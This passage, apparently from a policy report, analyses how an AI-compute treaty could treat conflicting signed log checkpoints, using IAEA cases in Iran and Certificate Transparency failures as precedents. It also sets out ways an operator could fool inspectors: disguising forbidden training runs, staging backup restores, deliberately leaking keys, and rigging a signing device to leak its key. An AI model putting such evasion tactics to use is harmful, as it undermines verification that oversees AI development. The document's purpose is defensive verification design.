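Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have dealt with accounts of this kind. Iran imported 50 kilograms of depleted uranium dioxide in 1977, and in 1998 it declared 13.1 kilograms of it as lost in processing, which accounted for the missing material on paper. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2003), a report by the head of the IAEA, describes what had happened to that material. Iran had used some of it in undeclared chemical experiments. It had put about 6.9 kilograms more into targets that it irradiated in a reactor, and had separated a small amount of plutonium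 from some of them. Iran admitted to the chemical experiments only after the IAEA analyzed waste in July 2003 and found a compound that Iran claimed never to have made.

A laboratory could record a forbidden run as failed jobs, hardware downtime or customer traffic, and its chip-hour accounts would still balance. It could also use chips that it never declared. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sees No New Nuclear Signs in Iran*, the IAEA found that Iran had accounted for all its declared nuclear material, but the agency still could not conclude that there was no undeclared material.

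Baker and colleagues allow for parties that try to fake proof of compliance, and Scher and Thiergart consider states that might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Such a state could afford the staff and fake workloads needed to keep a lie consistent.

A signed log still makes lying harder because the operator must commit to a false account early. In 2003 Iran changed its account several times as inspectors confronted it with new evidence, and the IAEA described its information as "changing and contradictory". An operator with a signed log can change its account either by adding a correction, which every inspector will see, or by rewriting the old entry, which creates conflicting checkpoints if anyone kept a checkpoint from before the change.

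### Three rules a treaty could adopt

Treitz and Künnemann treat punishment as outside the protocol but the exact conditions for blaming someone as part of it, and they find that certificate logs do not yet specify those conditions fully. If a treaty is equally vague, the parties will have to decide the legal consequences of equivocation after the first case, when everyone already knows whose key signed the checkpoints. The drafters could instead settle this in advance by making equivocation a breach in itself, a presumption of breach that the accused party has to rebut, or only grounds for an inspection.

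Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for the strictest of these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that safeguards agreements require states to declare their entire inventory of certain nuclear materials. In June 2003, the IAEA director general reported in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* that Iran had failed to meet its obligations by not declaring about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium imported in 1991. The quantity was modest, and the uranium would have needed further processing for use in a weapon. In his November report, he listed more failures, called them breaches, and said he had so far seen no evidence of a link to a weapons programme. Iran's incomplete declarations put it in breach, regardless of what it wanted the uranium for.

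The equivalent rule for logs would require only the first of the five claims and an agreed list of keys. A treaty body could reach a finding within a day, without asking anyone to reveal industrial or military secrets. The rule would give operators a strong reason to protect their keys and test their software. It would also match the existing technical standard for checkpoints, which makes no exception for accidents.

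The drawback is that it treats a state with a faulty server or a stolen key as a violator. A rival might even steal a key to fake a breach, and the finding could have consequences well beyond the log. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that Iran was in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026). The sequence doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack, but a government may reasonably hesitate to accept a treaty under which a software bug could put it in a similar position.

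In the nuclear precedent, too, a breach doesn't automatically lead to a finding of non-compliance. In 2022 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance and noted that the term still had no accepted definition. That gives the IAEA's board room to deal with complicated cases, but somewhat weakens the system's credibility. The board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 and reported it to the UN Security Council, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) recounts, but made no such finding over Egypt's repeated failures to report material and facilities. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* argues that the breaches by Egypt and South Korea were effectively non-compliance too, and that the board's responses added to the confusion. Even in Iran's case, the formal finding came in September 2005, more than two years after the June 2003 report.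 If negotiators want a strict rule, the treaty should therefore state exactly which proof, checked against which key, constitutes the breach.

A gentler rule would presume that the operator acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise. The European Union applies this presumption to "qualified" providers of electronic signatures, certificates and similar services, which are supervised more closely than ordinary providers. If an ordinary provider breaks its duties and causes damage, the injured customer has to prove intention or negligence. The presumption would suit a log operator well, because the operator controls the servers, the signing device and the staff who could explain what happened.

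The treaty would have to specify which claims it presumes to be true. It seems fair to presume that the operator signed both checkpoints and was at least careless. Presuming that the missing entries record a forbidden run is much harsher, because an innocent operator that has lost one version of the log may have no way to disprove it. Any rebuttal also requires opening sensitive systems to rivals, so a government with legitimate secrets might choose not to offer one.

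In the nuclear case of Iran, such a stalemate has lasted at least a year. In its 2025 resolution, the board stated that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted material to weapons, but did not assert that Iran had done so. The board repeated that finding in June 2026, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), and regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy its non-compliance in the twelve months since.

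The mildest rule would treat conflicting checkpoints only as a reason to investigate further. This rule fits what the proof shows, and states would find it the easiest to accept. Small discrepancies can lead inspectors to important facts. In March 2003, IAEA inspectors noticed that a cylinder of uranium gas in Iran was lighter than declared. The IAEA reported that June that Iranian officials blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms. By the end of October, after more inspections and sampling, the officials had admitted using the gas to test centrifuges.

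An inspection-only rule barely deters a party that expects inspections anyway, and it gives the accused time to destroy evidence. Iran at first refused the agency's February 2003 request to visit the workshop where it had tested those centrifuges, and inspectors could not take samples there until August. Those samples still revealed particles of enriched uranium. A deleted training run leaves nothing comparable on the chips, so a six-month delay in an AI case might leave inspectors with no evidence.

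The best arrangement is probably to combine the rules, applying each to the claims it suits. Equivocation would count as a breach of the duty to keep one log, but the finding would not cover forbidden training. The treaty would presume that the operator signed both checkpoints and was at least careless, unless the operator proved otherwise. Inspectors would still have to determine whether the missing entries record a forbidden run, and they would need the right to copy both histories and the related job records within days of the proof.

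## Can the accused party blame a software fault?

An accused party can credibly blame a software fault, because all the well-documented cases of conflicting checkpoints in certificate logs were accidents. Even if a fault was the cause, the operator still issued conflicting checkpoints, and Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting the logs in those earlier cases anyway. In a treaty dispute, however, a genuine fault would defeat the more serious charge that the operator meant to deceive, so inspectors need ways to tell a genuine fault from an invented one.

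### How certificate logs fail

Andrew Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, a talk from 2025, counted 23 failures of certificate logs since 2016. Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a monitor that has caught many of them. He classes 16 as fatal. Four of those were inconsistent tree heads, the certificate-log term for conflicting checkpoints. The incidents of this kind that he dates happened in 2016, 2017 and 2020, and the last one hit two logs at once. He gives these causes for the 23 failures:

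| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Promising to include entries before adding them to the log | 6 |
| Unsuitable storage, mainly databases | 6 |
| Unknown, but probably early promises again | 4 |
| Software that a configuration mistake can break | 2 |
| Cosmic ray, meaning a random hardware error | 2 |
| Manual administration | 1 |
| Too few resources | 1 |
| Security breach | 1 |

None of the listed failures is attributed to deceit. One was a security breach that exposed a log's private key, which raises a different defence. Most of the others were outages, missed deadlines or forgotten entries. The conflicting checkpoints came from ordinary mistakes, and the operators' explanations show what an honest accident looks like.

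### Izenpe, Venafi and Trust Asia

In 2016 the Spanish certificate company Izenpe was using the same key for its test log and its production log. Edgecombe (2016), in *Izenpe test and production logs use the same key*, showed how someone could exploit this. He submitted a certificate to the test log and got back a signed promise to log it, which browsers would accept as the production log's. More than 24 hours later, the production log still didn't contain the certificate. Izenpe replied that the test log was only for development and had its own database, and that the mistake affected one trusted certificate, for a test website. It admitted that reusing the key was wrong and shut the test log down.

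Ayer confirmed the finding and called for the log's removal. Anyone could now collect two validly signed checkpoints that no consistency proof would connect, and Ayer said this had to count as incontrovertible proof of misbehaviour. Any operator caught with two histories could claim that one was a test, and Ayer argued that Certificate Transparency would be worthless if operators could explain away a conflict by saying that one checkpoint came from a different log.

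Chrome, which decides for itself which logs to trust, took the same position. Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, accepted that key reuse was the cause but still removed the log. Izenpe could apply again with a new key.

Treaty drafters could avoid some of this trouble by requiring each checkpoint to name its log. A certificate log's key was its only identifier, but a checkpoint in C2SP's format also carries the log's name, so a test log with its own name would not conflict with the real one even if both used the same key. The treaty would then need a closed list of names for each key. Otherwise a laboratory could record its forbidden runs in a "test" log that inspectors don't know about.

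The American security company Venafi split its log on 28 February 2017, during an outage of Amazon's cloud storage. Ayer (2017), in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, reported the conflict within two hours, and Venafi's engineers later posted a timeline in the same discussion:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:42 | Venafi signs a checkpoint for 90,155 entries |
| 17:36 | The last successful backup |
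| 17:38 | Backups start to fail, while the log keeps growing |
| 18:42 | Venafi signs a checkpoint for 90,167 entries |
| 18:55 | Amazon's scaling system shuts the server down |
| 22:22 | A new server restores the old backup and signs a checkpoint for 90,161 entries |
| 22:25 | Venafi notices and stops the server |
| 22:32 | The correct history is back, with 90,167 entries |

Nine monitors collected the bad checkpoint in the roughly two minutes it was public. The new server had added waiting certificates to the restored log in a different order, so some positions held different certificates. Venafi compared the two histories and found that all six of the newest entries under the bad checkpoint were also in the good history, which contained six more.

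Trust Asia, a Chinese certificate company, had a similar accident in November 2020. Ayer (2020), in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, posted two checkpoints from one of its logs. The first, timestamped 12:21 UTC on 4 November, covered 228,935 entries. The second, from about two hours later, covered 455,962. Ayer had downloaded the log's entries and used them to compute the correct root hash at the smaller size. His result began with "kuX6", but the signed root began with "5BNL". This is the same test as in an inconsistency proof, except that he used the full list of entries instead of a few hashes.

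Trust Asia asked how it could check this. Ayer pointed its engineers to ctclient, a free program from Google that requests a consistency proof between two given checkpoints from a log and verifies the answer. The Chrome team then confirmed the conflict. Kurt Roeckx, who kept his own collection of checkpoints, noticed that the log had signed one for 454,600 entries a third of a second after the one for 228,935, although it normally signed one a minute. The log had already passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier, on 21 October.

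The explanation came a few hours later. Trust Asia had cloned its production system to run stress tests. The test machines mistakenly used the production system's directory service, which its servers use to find each other, and no network barrier separated the two systems. Some production servers then stored new entries in the test database. Trust Asia used Google's log software, and Al Cutter of Google explained that it normally rejects requests for a log whose internal number it doesn't recognize, but it accepted these because the clone had the same number as the original.

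Chrome retired both affected logs because of the nature of the failure. Trust Asia built a replacement for the 2021 log, and *Add new TrustAsia CT2021 CT Log as Qualified* (O'Brien, 2021) records its acceptance the following May.

### Yeti 2022 and the flipped bit

A log can also fail without signing two histories. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed a root hash from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and it didn't match the one the log had signed. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), a post by alt-c on Ayer's blog, traces the mismatch to a single entry, number 65,562,066. The operator said one bit had changed before the log signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested this by flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn, and one of the 256 variants matched the signed tree.

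The operator couldn't repair the log. That would have required finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody can do in practice. It also couldn't sign a corrected root, because it had already signed a root for that number of entries, and signing a different one would have been equivocation.

Inspectors should distinguish such a case from conflicting checkpoints, because only one signed history existed. The evidence against the log was that its published entries didn't match that history. The excuse was also unusually easy to verify, since outsiders could check it without the operator's internal records. If the operator had swapped in a different entry, the hash would have been completely different. The chance that an unrelated hash differs from the correct one in exactly one bit is 256 in 2²⁵⁶. When the excuse is a restored backup or a misdirected test machine, outsiders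 have to rely much more on what the operator tells them.

### The argument over Venafi

The Chrome team took two weeks to decide how to respond to Venafi, and the discussion on its public mailing list is the closest thing so far to a trial of the accident defence. Ben Laurie, who had helped to design Certificate Transparency, argued for leniency. He wrote that Venafi had met the intent of the system, if not the letter, provided that every certificate under the bad checkpoint was now in the log and that the certificates and their times were otherwise unremarkable. He said that perfectly reliable logs are impossible and that removal is enormously damaging to an operator. He would therefore have spared operators whose mistakes were explained, fixed and demonstrably harmless. Monitors could be told to ignore the one bad checkpoint.

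Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team worried that, after signing the bad checkpoint, Venafi's server might have promised to include another certificate, then lost it when the good history was restored. Neither checkpoint would cover that certificate, and outsiders would learn of it only if somebody produced the promise. Laurie answered that any log can break an unseen promise at any time, so the fault hadn't changed anyone's situation. He seems right. Venafi also said that it had issued no promises while the bad checkpoint was current, and offered its data as evidence.

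Ayer's objection was harder to answer, because a log can't take back a signed checkpoint. Cert Spotter had accepted the bad history, so it now rejected every new entry in the good one, already more than a thousand. Monitors that didn't check root hashes had unknowingly missed the certificates at four positions. Engineers could have built a system for revoking checkpoints, but that would have taken time and made every monitor more complicated. Ayer also pointed out that outsiders couldn't distinguish Venafi's behaviour from a malicious operator's. Such an operator could show Google a complete history and everyone else a censored one, then blame an operational problem if caught.

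On 13 March, with the question still open, Venafi's backups failed again. A new server looked for the latest backup, found none, started an empty database and signed a checkpoint for zero entries. Clients fetched it about a hundred times in the two minutes before Venafi took the server out of service. Venafi reported this as a second inconsistency, but the checkpoint didn't conflict with any other, because an empty list is the beginning of every list. It did show the log shrinking from 91,945 entries to none, and a treaty would need a separate rule to forbid that.

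Chrome announced the removal the next day. In *Upcoming Log Removal*, Sleevi (2017) attributed the split to the cloud outage and praised Venafi for setting a new standard of disclosure, but called a consistent view of the log a critical security requirement. He was less categorical in his last message to the mailing list, writing that Chrome had erred on the side of caution, partly because of how existing monitors worked, and asking for ideas on how logs might recover from such faults.

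Chrome could be strict because the removal affected fewer than 2,000 certificates and Venafi already had a second log on trial. Certificates also carry promises from several logs, so losing one log doesn't stop them from working. A treaty body could retire a log just as readily and have the operator start another under a new key. Declaring a government guilty of deceit is a far more serious step, so the kind of evidence Laurie wanted to consider matters much more there. A sensible treaty would use Ayer's approach to decide what happens to the log and Laurie's to judge the party that ran it.

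### How inspectors could test a claimed fault

Inspectors should first ask for both histories from the point where they diverge, because each kind of fault leaves a recognisable pattern. After a stale restore, the two histories agree up to the time of the backup, and only the newest entries go missing or change order. A test log that shares the production key has a different history from the start. None of the accidents described above would explain two histories that differ in one old entry but agree on the thousands that follow.

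The content of the missing entries also matters. Suppose a log has 5,000 entries, ten of which record large training runs, and a bad restore loses the last six. If the large runs are spread evenly through the log, the chance that at least one is among the six is about 1.2 per cent. A software fault is therefore a less plausible explanation if the lost entries include the one the operator's rivals were looking for than if all six were routine customer jobs.

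The operator may no longer have one of the histories, so inspectors should keep their own copies. In the Venafi case, one Google engineer helped run two monitors, but both had checked the log just before and just after the split, so he had to ask other people for the disputed entries. Roeckx had downloaded them while the bad server was still running. Treaty inspectorates could routinely fetch new entries with every checkpoint. This would reveal little if the entries are only hashes of job records.

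Backups and machine records should show the fault as it happened. Venafi could point to an Amazon outage that it could not have staged. Trust Asia described many server errors during stress tests that reached about 70,000 submissions a minute. But most such records come from the accused, and a government laboratory with its own data centre would have no cloud company to confirm its account. A treaty could require operators to deposit a hash of their server records with a witness every day. Operators could then disclose the records after an accusation, but could not alter them without detection.

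Timestamps can support an explanation or expose gaps in it. In Roeckx's collection, the Trust Asia log passed 228,935 entries between 02:30 and 02:34 UTC on 21 October. Trust Asia also gave 02:32 that morning as the time of the last promises in two other logs on the test system. Both times fit a clone made at about that time. However, Trust Asia wrote that the test machine went online at about 21:40 China time, or 13:40 UTC, and the conflicting checkpoint carries a time 79 minutes earlier. The machine may simply have connected sooner than the engineers thought. Nobody on the mailing list raised the discrepancy, but the accuser's lawyers certainly would in a treaty dispute.

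Inspectors should then check who received which checkpoint. Venafi's bad checkpoint went to whoever asked during those two minutes. If a fault gave each of ten inspectorates, five allies and five rivals, one of two histories at random, only 2 of the 1,024 possible outcomes would separate the allies from the rivals. Such a split could still be innocent, because an operator might serve each region from a different data centre, and a fault in one would affect neighbouring countries together. To rule this out, inspectors would need to see how requests reached the servers.

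An accidental split is also likely to be short. Venafi stopped the faulty server within three minutes, before anyone had complained. A deceiver has to keep the split going for as long as any inspector holds a false checkpoint. But a short split should count in the operator's favour only if the operator ended it without prompting. A laboratory that learns its inspectors are about to compare checkpoints has a strong incentive to claim a software fault before they do. A deadline for reporting faults, counted from the first bad checkpoint, would make that excuse harder to use.

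Inspectors could also ask the operator to reproduce the fault on spare machines using the same backup. This would work for a stale restore, but it might not work for Venafi's second failure, which depended on a server shutting down during a backup.

A careful deceiver could pass most of these tests by waiting for a real outage, deliberately restoring an old backup and showing the result to one inspector. But a staged restore can hide only the newest entries, and only for as long as an engineer might take to notice a genuine fault, so it would be of little use for hiding a training run that lasts several months.

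### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these findings. In terms of odds, it reads:

```
odds of deceit      odds of deceit       P(finding if deceit)
after finding    =  before finding   ×   --------------------

P(finding if fault)
```

The starting odds have to come from somewhere. Izenpe, Venafi and Trust Asia make three incidents, none of them known to be deceit. Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible rate of deceit as equally likely, puts the chance that the next incident is deceit at (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 per cent. That is odds of 1 to 4. The probabilities in the next table are invented for illustration:

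| Finding | If deceit | If fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split lasted more than a month | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 |
| Allies saw one history and rivals the other | 0.60 | 0.06 | 10 |
| The split ended within an hour and lost no important entry | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

If inspectors find a split that lasted for months and followed political lines, the odds of deceit become 1/4 × 25 × 10 = 62.5 to 1, and the probability rises from 20 to about 98 per cent. If they find a short and harmless split like Venafi's, the odds become 1/4 × 0.1, or 1 to 40, and the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

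Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent, which they may not be. A forgotten regional server could cause a split that is both long-lasting and geographical. If half of all long-lasting faults came from such servers and happened to follow political lines, the second ratio would fall from 10 to 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2. The odds of guilt would then be 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88 per cent. That may be enough to justify an intrusive inspection, but there would still be roughly one chance in eight that the operator is innocent.

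The starting odds are even more open to dispute. An accuser might start with odds of deceit of 1 to 1, and an ally of the accused with 1 to 100. If the first two findings in the table are treated as independent, the accuser would then put the probability of deceit at 99.6 per cent and the ally at 71 per cent, so even strong evidence would narrow their disagreement without ending it.

The certificate record is a poor basis for a treaty body's starting assumptions. Three incidents are a very small sample, and Ayer counts failures but not how many logs were running or for how long, so his figures give no yearly rate. The record also includes only splits that a monitor noticed, so a log that showed a false history to one carefully chosen victim might never appear in it.

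Governments also have different motives from certificate companies. Venafi had little to gain from presenting two histories and much to lose, whereas a state might gain months of undetected AI development. That makes deceit more likely than the record suggests. The effect of scale is less clear. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024) reports that this issuer alone creates more than four million certificates a day and submits each to two logs. Ayer's most common cause of failure, early promises, is partly a result of such volumes, because logs accept certificates faster than they can add them. A laboratory that logs a few hundred jobs a day would rarely have that problem, but its engineers could still reuse a key, restore an old backup or connect a test machine to the wrong system, and they would probably have less practice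 at running logs than Google or Let's Encrypt.

### Safeguards against accidental forks

Better software could prevent many of these accidents. Sunlight, the log program that Let's Encrypt helped to develop, uses a lock for this purpose. Valsorda (2023), in *The Sunlight CT log*, describes a small permanent database that stores the latest checkpoint of every log an operator runs, filed under a hash of the log's public key. About once a second, the server does the following:

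1. It stores the new entries and signs a checkpoint that covers them.
2. It asks the database to replace the old checkpoint with the new one, but only if the old one is still the checkpoint the server last saw.
3. If the replacement succeeds, the server publishes the new checkpoint. If another server has updated the log in the meantime, the replacement fails and the new checkpoint stays unpublished.

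This would have caught Izenpe's mistake, because the software will not start a new log under a key that is already in the database. It would also have helped Venafi, because a Sunlight server that restarts from an old backup compares the backup with the checkpoint in the database and detects that it is out of date. Ayer recommends the lock as a minimum requirement for log software and lists it as a remedy for the configuration mistakes of both 2016 and 2020. He estimates that the lock and his other recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

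Sunlight's server also holds each submission until the entry is in the log, and only then returns a promise, which includes the entry's position. This would partly address Sleevi's concern about unseen promises. If a fault later removed the entry, whoever held the promise could show where in the log the entry should be.

The lock has limits, some of which Valsorda acknowledges. It works only if every server uses the same database and nobody deletes it or restores an older version. Trust Asia's engineers cloned their production environment, and the lock would not protect a team that also cloned the lock's database. Valsorda suggests keeping only one suitable database in the operator's cloud account. The server also signs each checkpoint before checking the lock, so a conflicting checkpoint can exist inside the operator's systems even though the server never publishes it. A treaty that forbids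 even signing a conflicting checkpoint would need a stricter design, perhaps with the check built into the device that holds the key.

The lock makes accidental splits rarer but leaves deceit as common as before, because an operator that wants two histories can bypass its own lock. This weakens the accident defence. If the lock cut accidental splits to a tenth, the starting odds of deceit to accident in the example would go from 1:4 to 10:4, and the probability of deceit would be 71 per cent before inspectors had looked at anything else. An honest operator should still want the lock, because it makes an accidental split much less likely. If one happens anyway, the operator will have to explain only how two histories got past the lock.

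Witnesses provide a similar check that the operator doesn't control. A witness that had approved Venafi's checkpoint for 90,167 entries would have refused to sign the later one for 90,161. If treaty inspectors accepted only checkpoints with enough witness signatures, an operator that restored an old backup would be refused within seconds and could fix the fault before any inspector relied on the wrong history.

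## Can the accused party say that its key was stolen or its signature forged?

An accused party can make either claim, but theft is its strongest defence, because a signature made with a stolen key is identical to the owner's. Forgery means producing a valid signature without having the key. That claim was close to hopeless until December 2026, when the US government and two AI companies disclosed weaknesses in some widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms. Witness signatures and prompt reporting of lost keys would greatly weaken the theft defence, and newer signature algorithms would do the same to the forgery defence.

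### Theft, framing and deliberate leaks

An operator can claim that its key was stolen to explain any pair of conflicting checkpoints. If it blames a software fault instead, it has to describe a fault that fits the two histories, and inspectors can compare its account with backups and server records. Even a complete lack of traces at the laboratory doesn't disprove theft, because the thief may have signed on a computer in another country. The non-frameability proofs don't rule out theft either, because they assume that the operator kept its key secret.

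A rival state also has a motive to steal the key, and the motive grows with the penalty for equivocation. With the key, the rival could take a genuine checkpoint for 5,000 entries, replace the root hash with a random value and sign the result. It would then hold a valid proof of equivocation without knowing anything about the laboratory's work.

A guilty party could also leak its own key deliberately. Suppose a laboratory learns that two inspectorates are about to compare checkpoints, so it posts its private key anonymously on the internet and announces a break-in. Anyone could then have signed either checkpoint, so the two checkpoints incriminate the laboratory only if someone can show that both existed before the leak. The leak also casts doubt on every undated checkpoint signed with that key. Nobody can tell a leak from a theft by examining the key, so a treaty needs evidence that doesn't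 depend on how well the accused protected it.

### Simmons's solution for a nuclear test ban

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. To verify a test ban, one country (the monitor) would place instruments on the territory of another (the host). The monitor had to be sure that the host hadn't altered the data, and the host wanted to read every message to check that it contained only the data.

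*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains why a single shared key fails. If the host has the key in advance, it can read each message before it leaves but can also forge messages. If the host gets the key only afterwards, it has to trust the monitor in the meantime. With a pair of keys, the instrument can hold the one that encrypts and the host the one that decrypts, so the host can read messages but not forge them. But the monitor's side still controls the secret key, so it could invent data showing an explosion, and a third country could not tell.

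*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a system that chains together authentication channels supplied separately by the host, the monitor and third parties. Each participant has to trust only the part it supplied, and no data has to be kept secret from anyone. Nobody can make an undetectable forgery unless all the parties collude, and no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data.

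A treaty might require each checkpoint to be signed by the laboratory, a foreign inspectorate and a neutral state. Someone who stole only the laboratory's key could not then complete a false checkpoint. Leaking its own key would not help the laboratory disown an old checkpoint, because the other two signatures would still authenticate it.

Simmons assumed that the instruments worked and that cheating could only involve the data they produced. But a laboratory writes its own log entries, so an entry can be false even if it has all three signatures. Requiring every party's signature also lets any party halt the log by refusing to sign.

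His 1985 paper raises a further problem about who builds the signing device. Many signature schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message, and the choice among them can carry a hidden message. In his simplest example, two secret keys produce different ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text, so the choice of key sends a 0 or a 1. In two signature schemes of the time, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

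A rigged signing device could use this freedom to leak its own key. It could keep trying random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature matched the next eight bits of the key. The device would leak a 256-bit key in 32 checkpoints, all of them valid. An operator should therefore not accept a rival's device without examining it, and a claim that a key was stolen this way is not absurd. Simmons's approach suggests that each party should build its own signing device.

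### The DigiCert compromise of 2020

The best-documented case of a possibly stolen log key involves CT2, a certificate log run by the American company DigiCert. On 3 May 2020, DigiCert announced in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) that an intruder had compromised the log's signing key the evening before.

DigiCert managed the log's servers with Salt, a program that controls many machines from a central one. A recently disclosed flaw let anyone who could reach the central machine run commands on it without logging in. That machine was open to the internet because, Rowley explained, the cloud company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log. The intruder could have used it to get the signing key.

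Rowley doubted that this had happened. The intruder hadn't tried to hide, was running other services on the machines, and apparently hadn't noticed the keys. But DigiCert could not prove that the key was safe, so it assumed that the intruder had taken it. Another member of the mailing list, Matt Palmer, asked whether Salt kept a record of commands from outside, which might have shown whether the key was taken. Rowley's replies didn't address this.

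DigiCert also gave inconsistent times for the compromise. Rowley first put it at 7 p.m. on 2 May, then asked others to distrust everything after 17:00:02, the time of the last checkpoint he knew to be good. He confirmed that he meant Mountain Standard Time. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) gave the cut-off as 5 p.m. Mountain Daylight Time, which is an hour earlier, and described the key only as one that "may have been exposed". The difference didn't matter for CT2. But if someone had found a conflicting checkpoint signed in the hour between the two cut-offs, a thief could have signed it according to one of DigiCert's statements but not the other.

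Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome can't distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour, so it treats nearly every incident as intentional. Chrome can be this strict because no certificate depends on a single log.

Chrome still partly trusted promises that CT2 had signed no later than 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log stopped accepting entries. When a reader asked why this cutoff was about a day after the suspected theft, O'Brien answered that it was unrelated to when somebody might have misused the key. An earlier cutoff would have broken valid certificates without protecting anyone, since each also had a promise from another log.

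A treaty body could retire a log just as quickly, but it would have to be more careful about the date, because the date may show whether the laboratory or a thief signed the second checkpoint. Chrome also never had to find out whether the intruder took the key. When Palmer asked who had designed and approved the exposed system, Ryan Sleevi objected that the questions came close to blaming individuals, and O'Brien ended the discussion that evening because Chrome appeared to have the data it needed. Reviews without blame encourage operators to report their failures, but a treaty inquiry will still have to ask who could reach the key.

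### Is theft more plausible now?

AI is making break-ins faster and cheaper. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in almost any software, including several major cryptographic libraries. Programs that sign checkpoints depend on such libraries.

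A treaty body should therefore take a claim of theft more seriously than it would if it looked only at the record of certificate logs. But the NCSC also said that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and an operator that loses its key through a known flaw has usually been careless, even if it deceived no one. Ordinary criminals also have little use for a log key, and the CT2 intruder seems to have ignored one. So an operator that blames a thief should be able to explain who would have wanted both to sign a false checkpoint and to show it to inspectors.

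### How inspectors could test a claim of theft

An operator that reports a lost key before anyone has found a conflict is more credible than one that reports it afterwards, because it gives up its key and invites an inspection without facing an accusation. A dishonest operator might still report a "possible" theft in case a conflict is found later, so the treaty should require every report to name the last good checkpoint, as Rowley's did, and to include a copy of the log up to that point. If an inspectorate later produces a conflicting checkpoint that provably existed before the reported theft, that theft can't explain it, and the operator has to change its account.

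Inspectors should then examine the device that held the key. A hardware security module stores a private key and signs on request without releasing it. Suppose the module also counts its signatures, and the laboratory has published 9,000 checkpoints. If the counter reads 9,001, the module also signed the conflicting checkpoint, so whoever requested that signature had access to the laboratory's systems. If it reads 9,000, someone signed elsewhere with a copy of the key. That supports the theft claim, unless the laboratory kept a copy before loading the key. Inspectors could rule out such a copy by watching the module generate its own key during setup.

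The count would be more useful inside the signed text of each checkpoint. If a monitor had kept every checkpoint it was shown and number 4,117 was missing, the module must have signed a checkpoint that the monitor never saw. Two different checkpoints with the number 4,117 would mean that a second copy of the key existed or that someone had tampered with the module. Counts that stay inside the laboratory are much weaker evidence, because the accused supplies them.

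The contents of the second history may show how much the signer knew. A thief who has only the key can sign a random root hash, or copy the published hashes and change one, but can't open the changed entry to reveal a real job with the right code, data and random bytes. If the accuser's version opens to a detailed record that matches the laboratory's private files, the signer had access to those files as well as the key.

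Being able to open the disputed entry doesn't prove that the laboratory signed, since one break-in can expose both the key and the files. The Salt flaw also let an attacker run commands on the log's servers. The test is more informative when nobody can open the entry. If the second history also consists of a single root hash that one rival presented, theft and framing become quite likely. They become very unlikely if the laboratory's own server gave inspectors the second history for three months.

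### Witness signatures as a check on theft

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that makes a stolen key nearly useless to a thief who wants to use it secretly. Users accept a statement only if enough witnesses have also signed it. The thief must therefore either steal the witnesses' keys too or send the false statement to an honest witness, who can make it public.

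In a treaty log, witness signatures would distinguish two situations that otherwise look the same. If a second, conflicting checkpoint has only the laboratory's signature, it shows that somebody used the key, possibly a thief. Producing one with a full set of witness signatures would take a much larger theft or a conspiracy. The treaty could therefore count only fully witnessed pairs as equivocation and treat a conflicting checkpoint signed only by the laboratory as a failure to control the key. This would not give a cheat a loophole as long as inspectors refused every checkpoint without witness signatures, because the cheat could not use an unwitnessed false history to deceive them.

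Take again the ten witness states, of which seven must sign. If exactly seven have signed the real checkpoint, the other three may be willing to sign a conflicting one, so a thief needs the keys of at least four of the original seven as well as the laboratory's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an intelligence agency has a 1 in 20 chance of stealing any given key. Without witnesses, that is also its chance of being able to frame the laboratory. With them, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that each theft succeeds or fails independently. If all the witnesses ran the same software and it had a flaw like the one in Salt, an agency might steal all their keys at once, so witnesses should use different software.

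Four governments working together could frame a rival whose key one of them had stolen, or help an ally show two histories, without stealing any witness keys. But each of the four would have to sign both checkpoints, and its signatures would be proof against it too. One government could claim that its key was stolen, but four such claims at once would be hard to believe.

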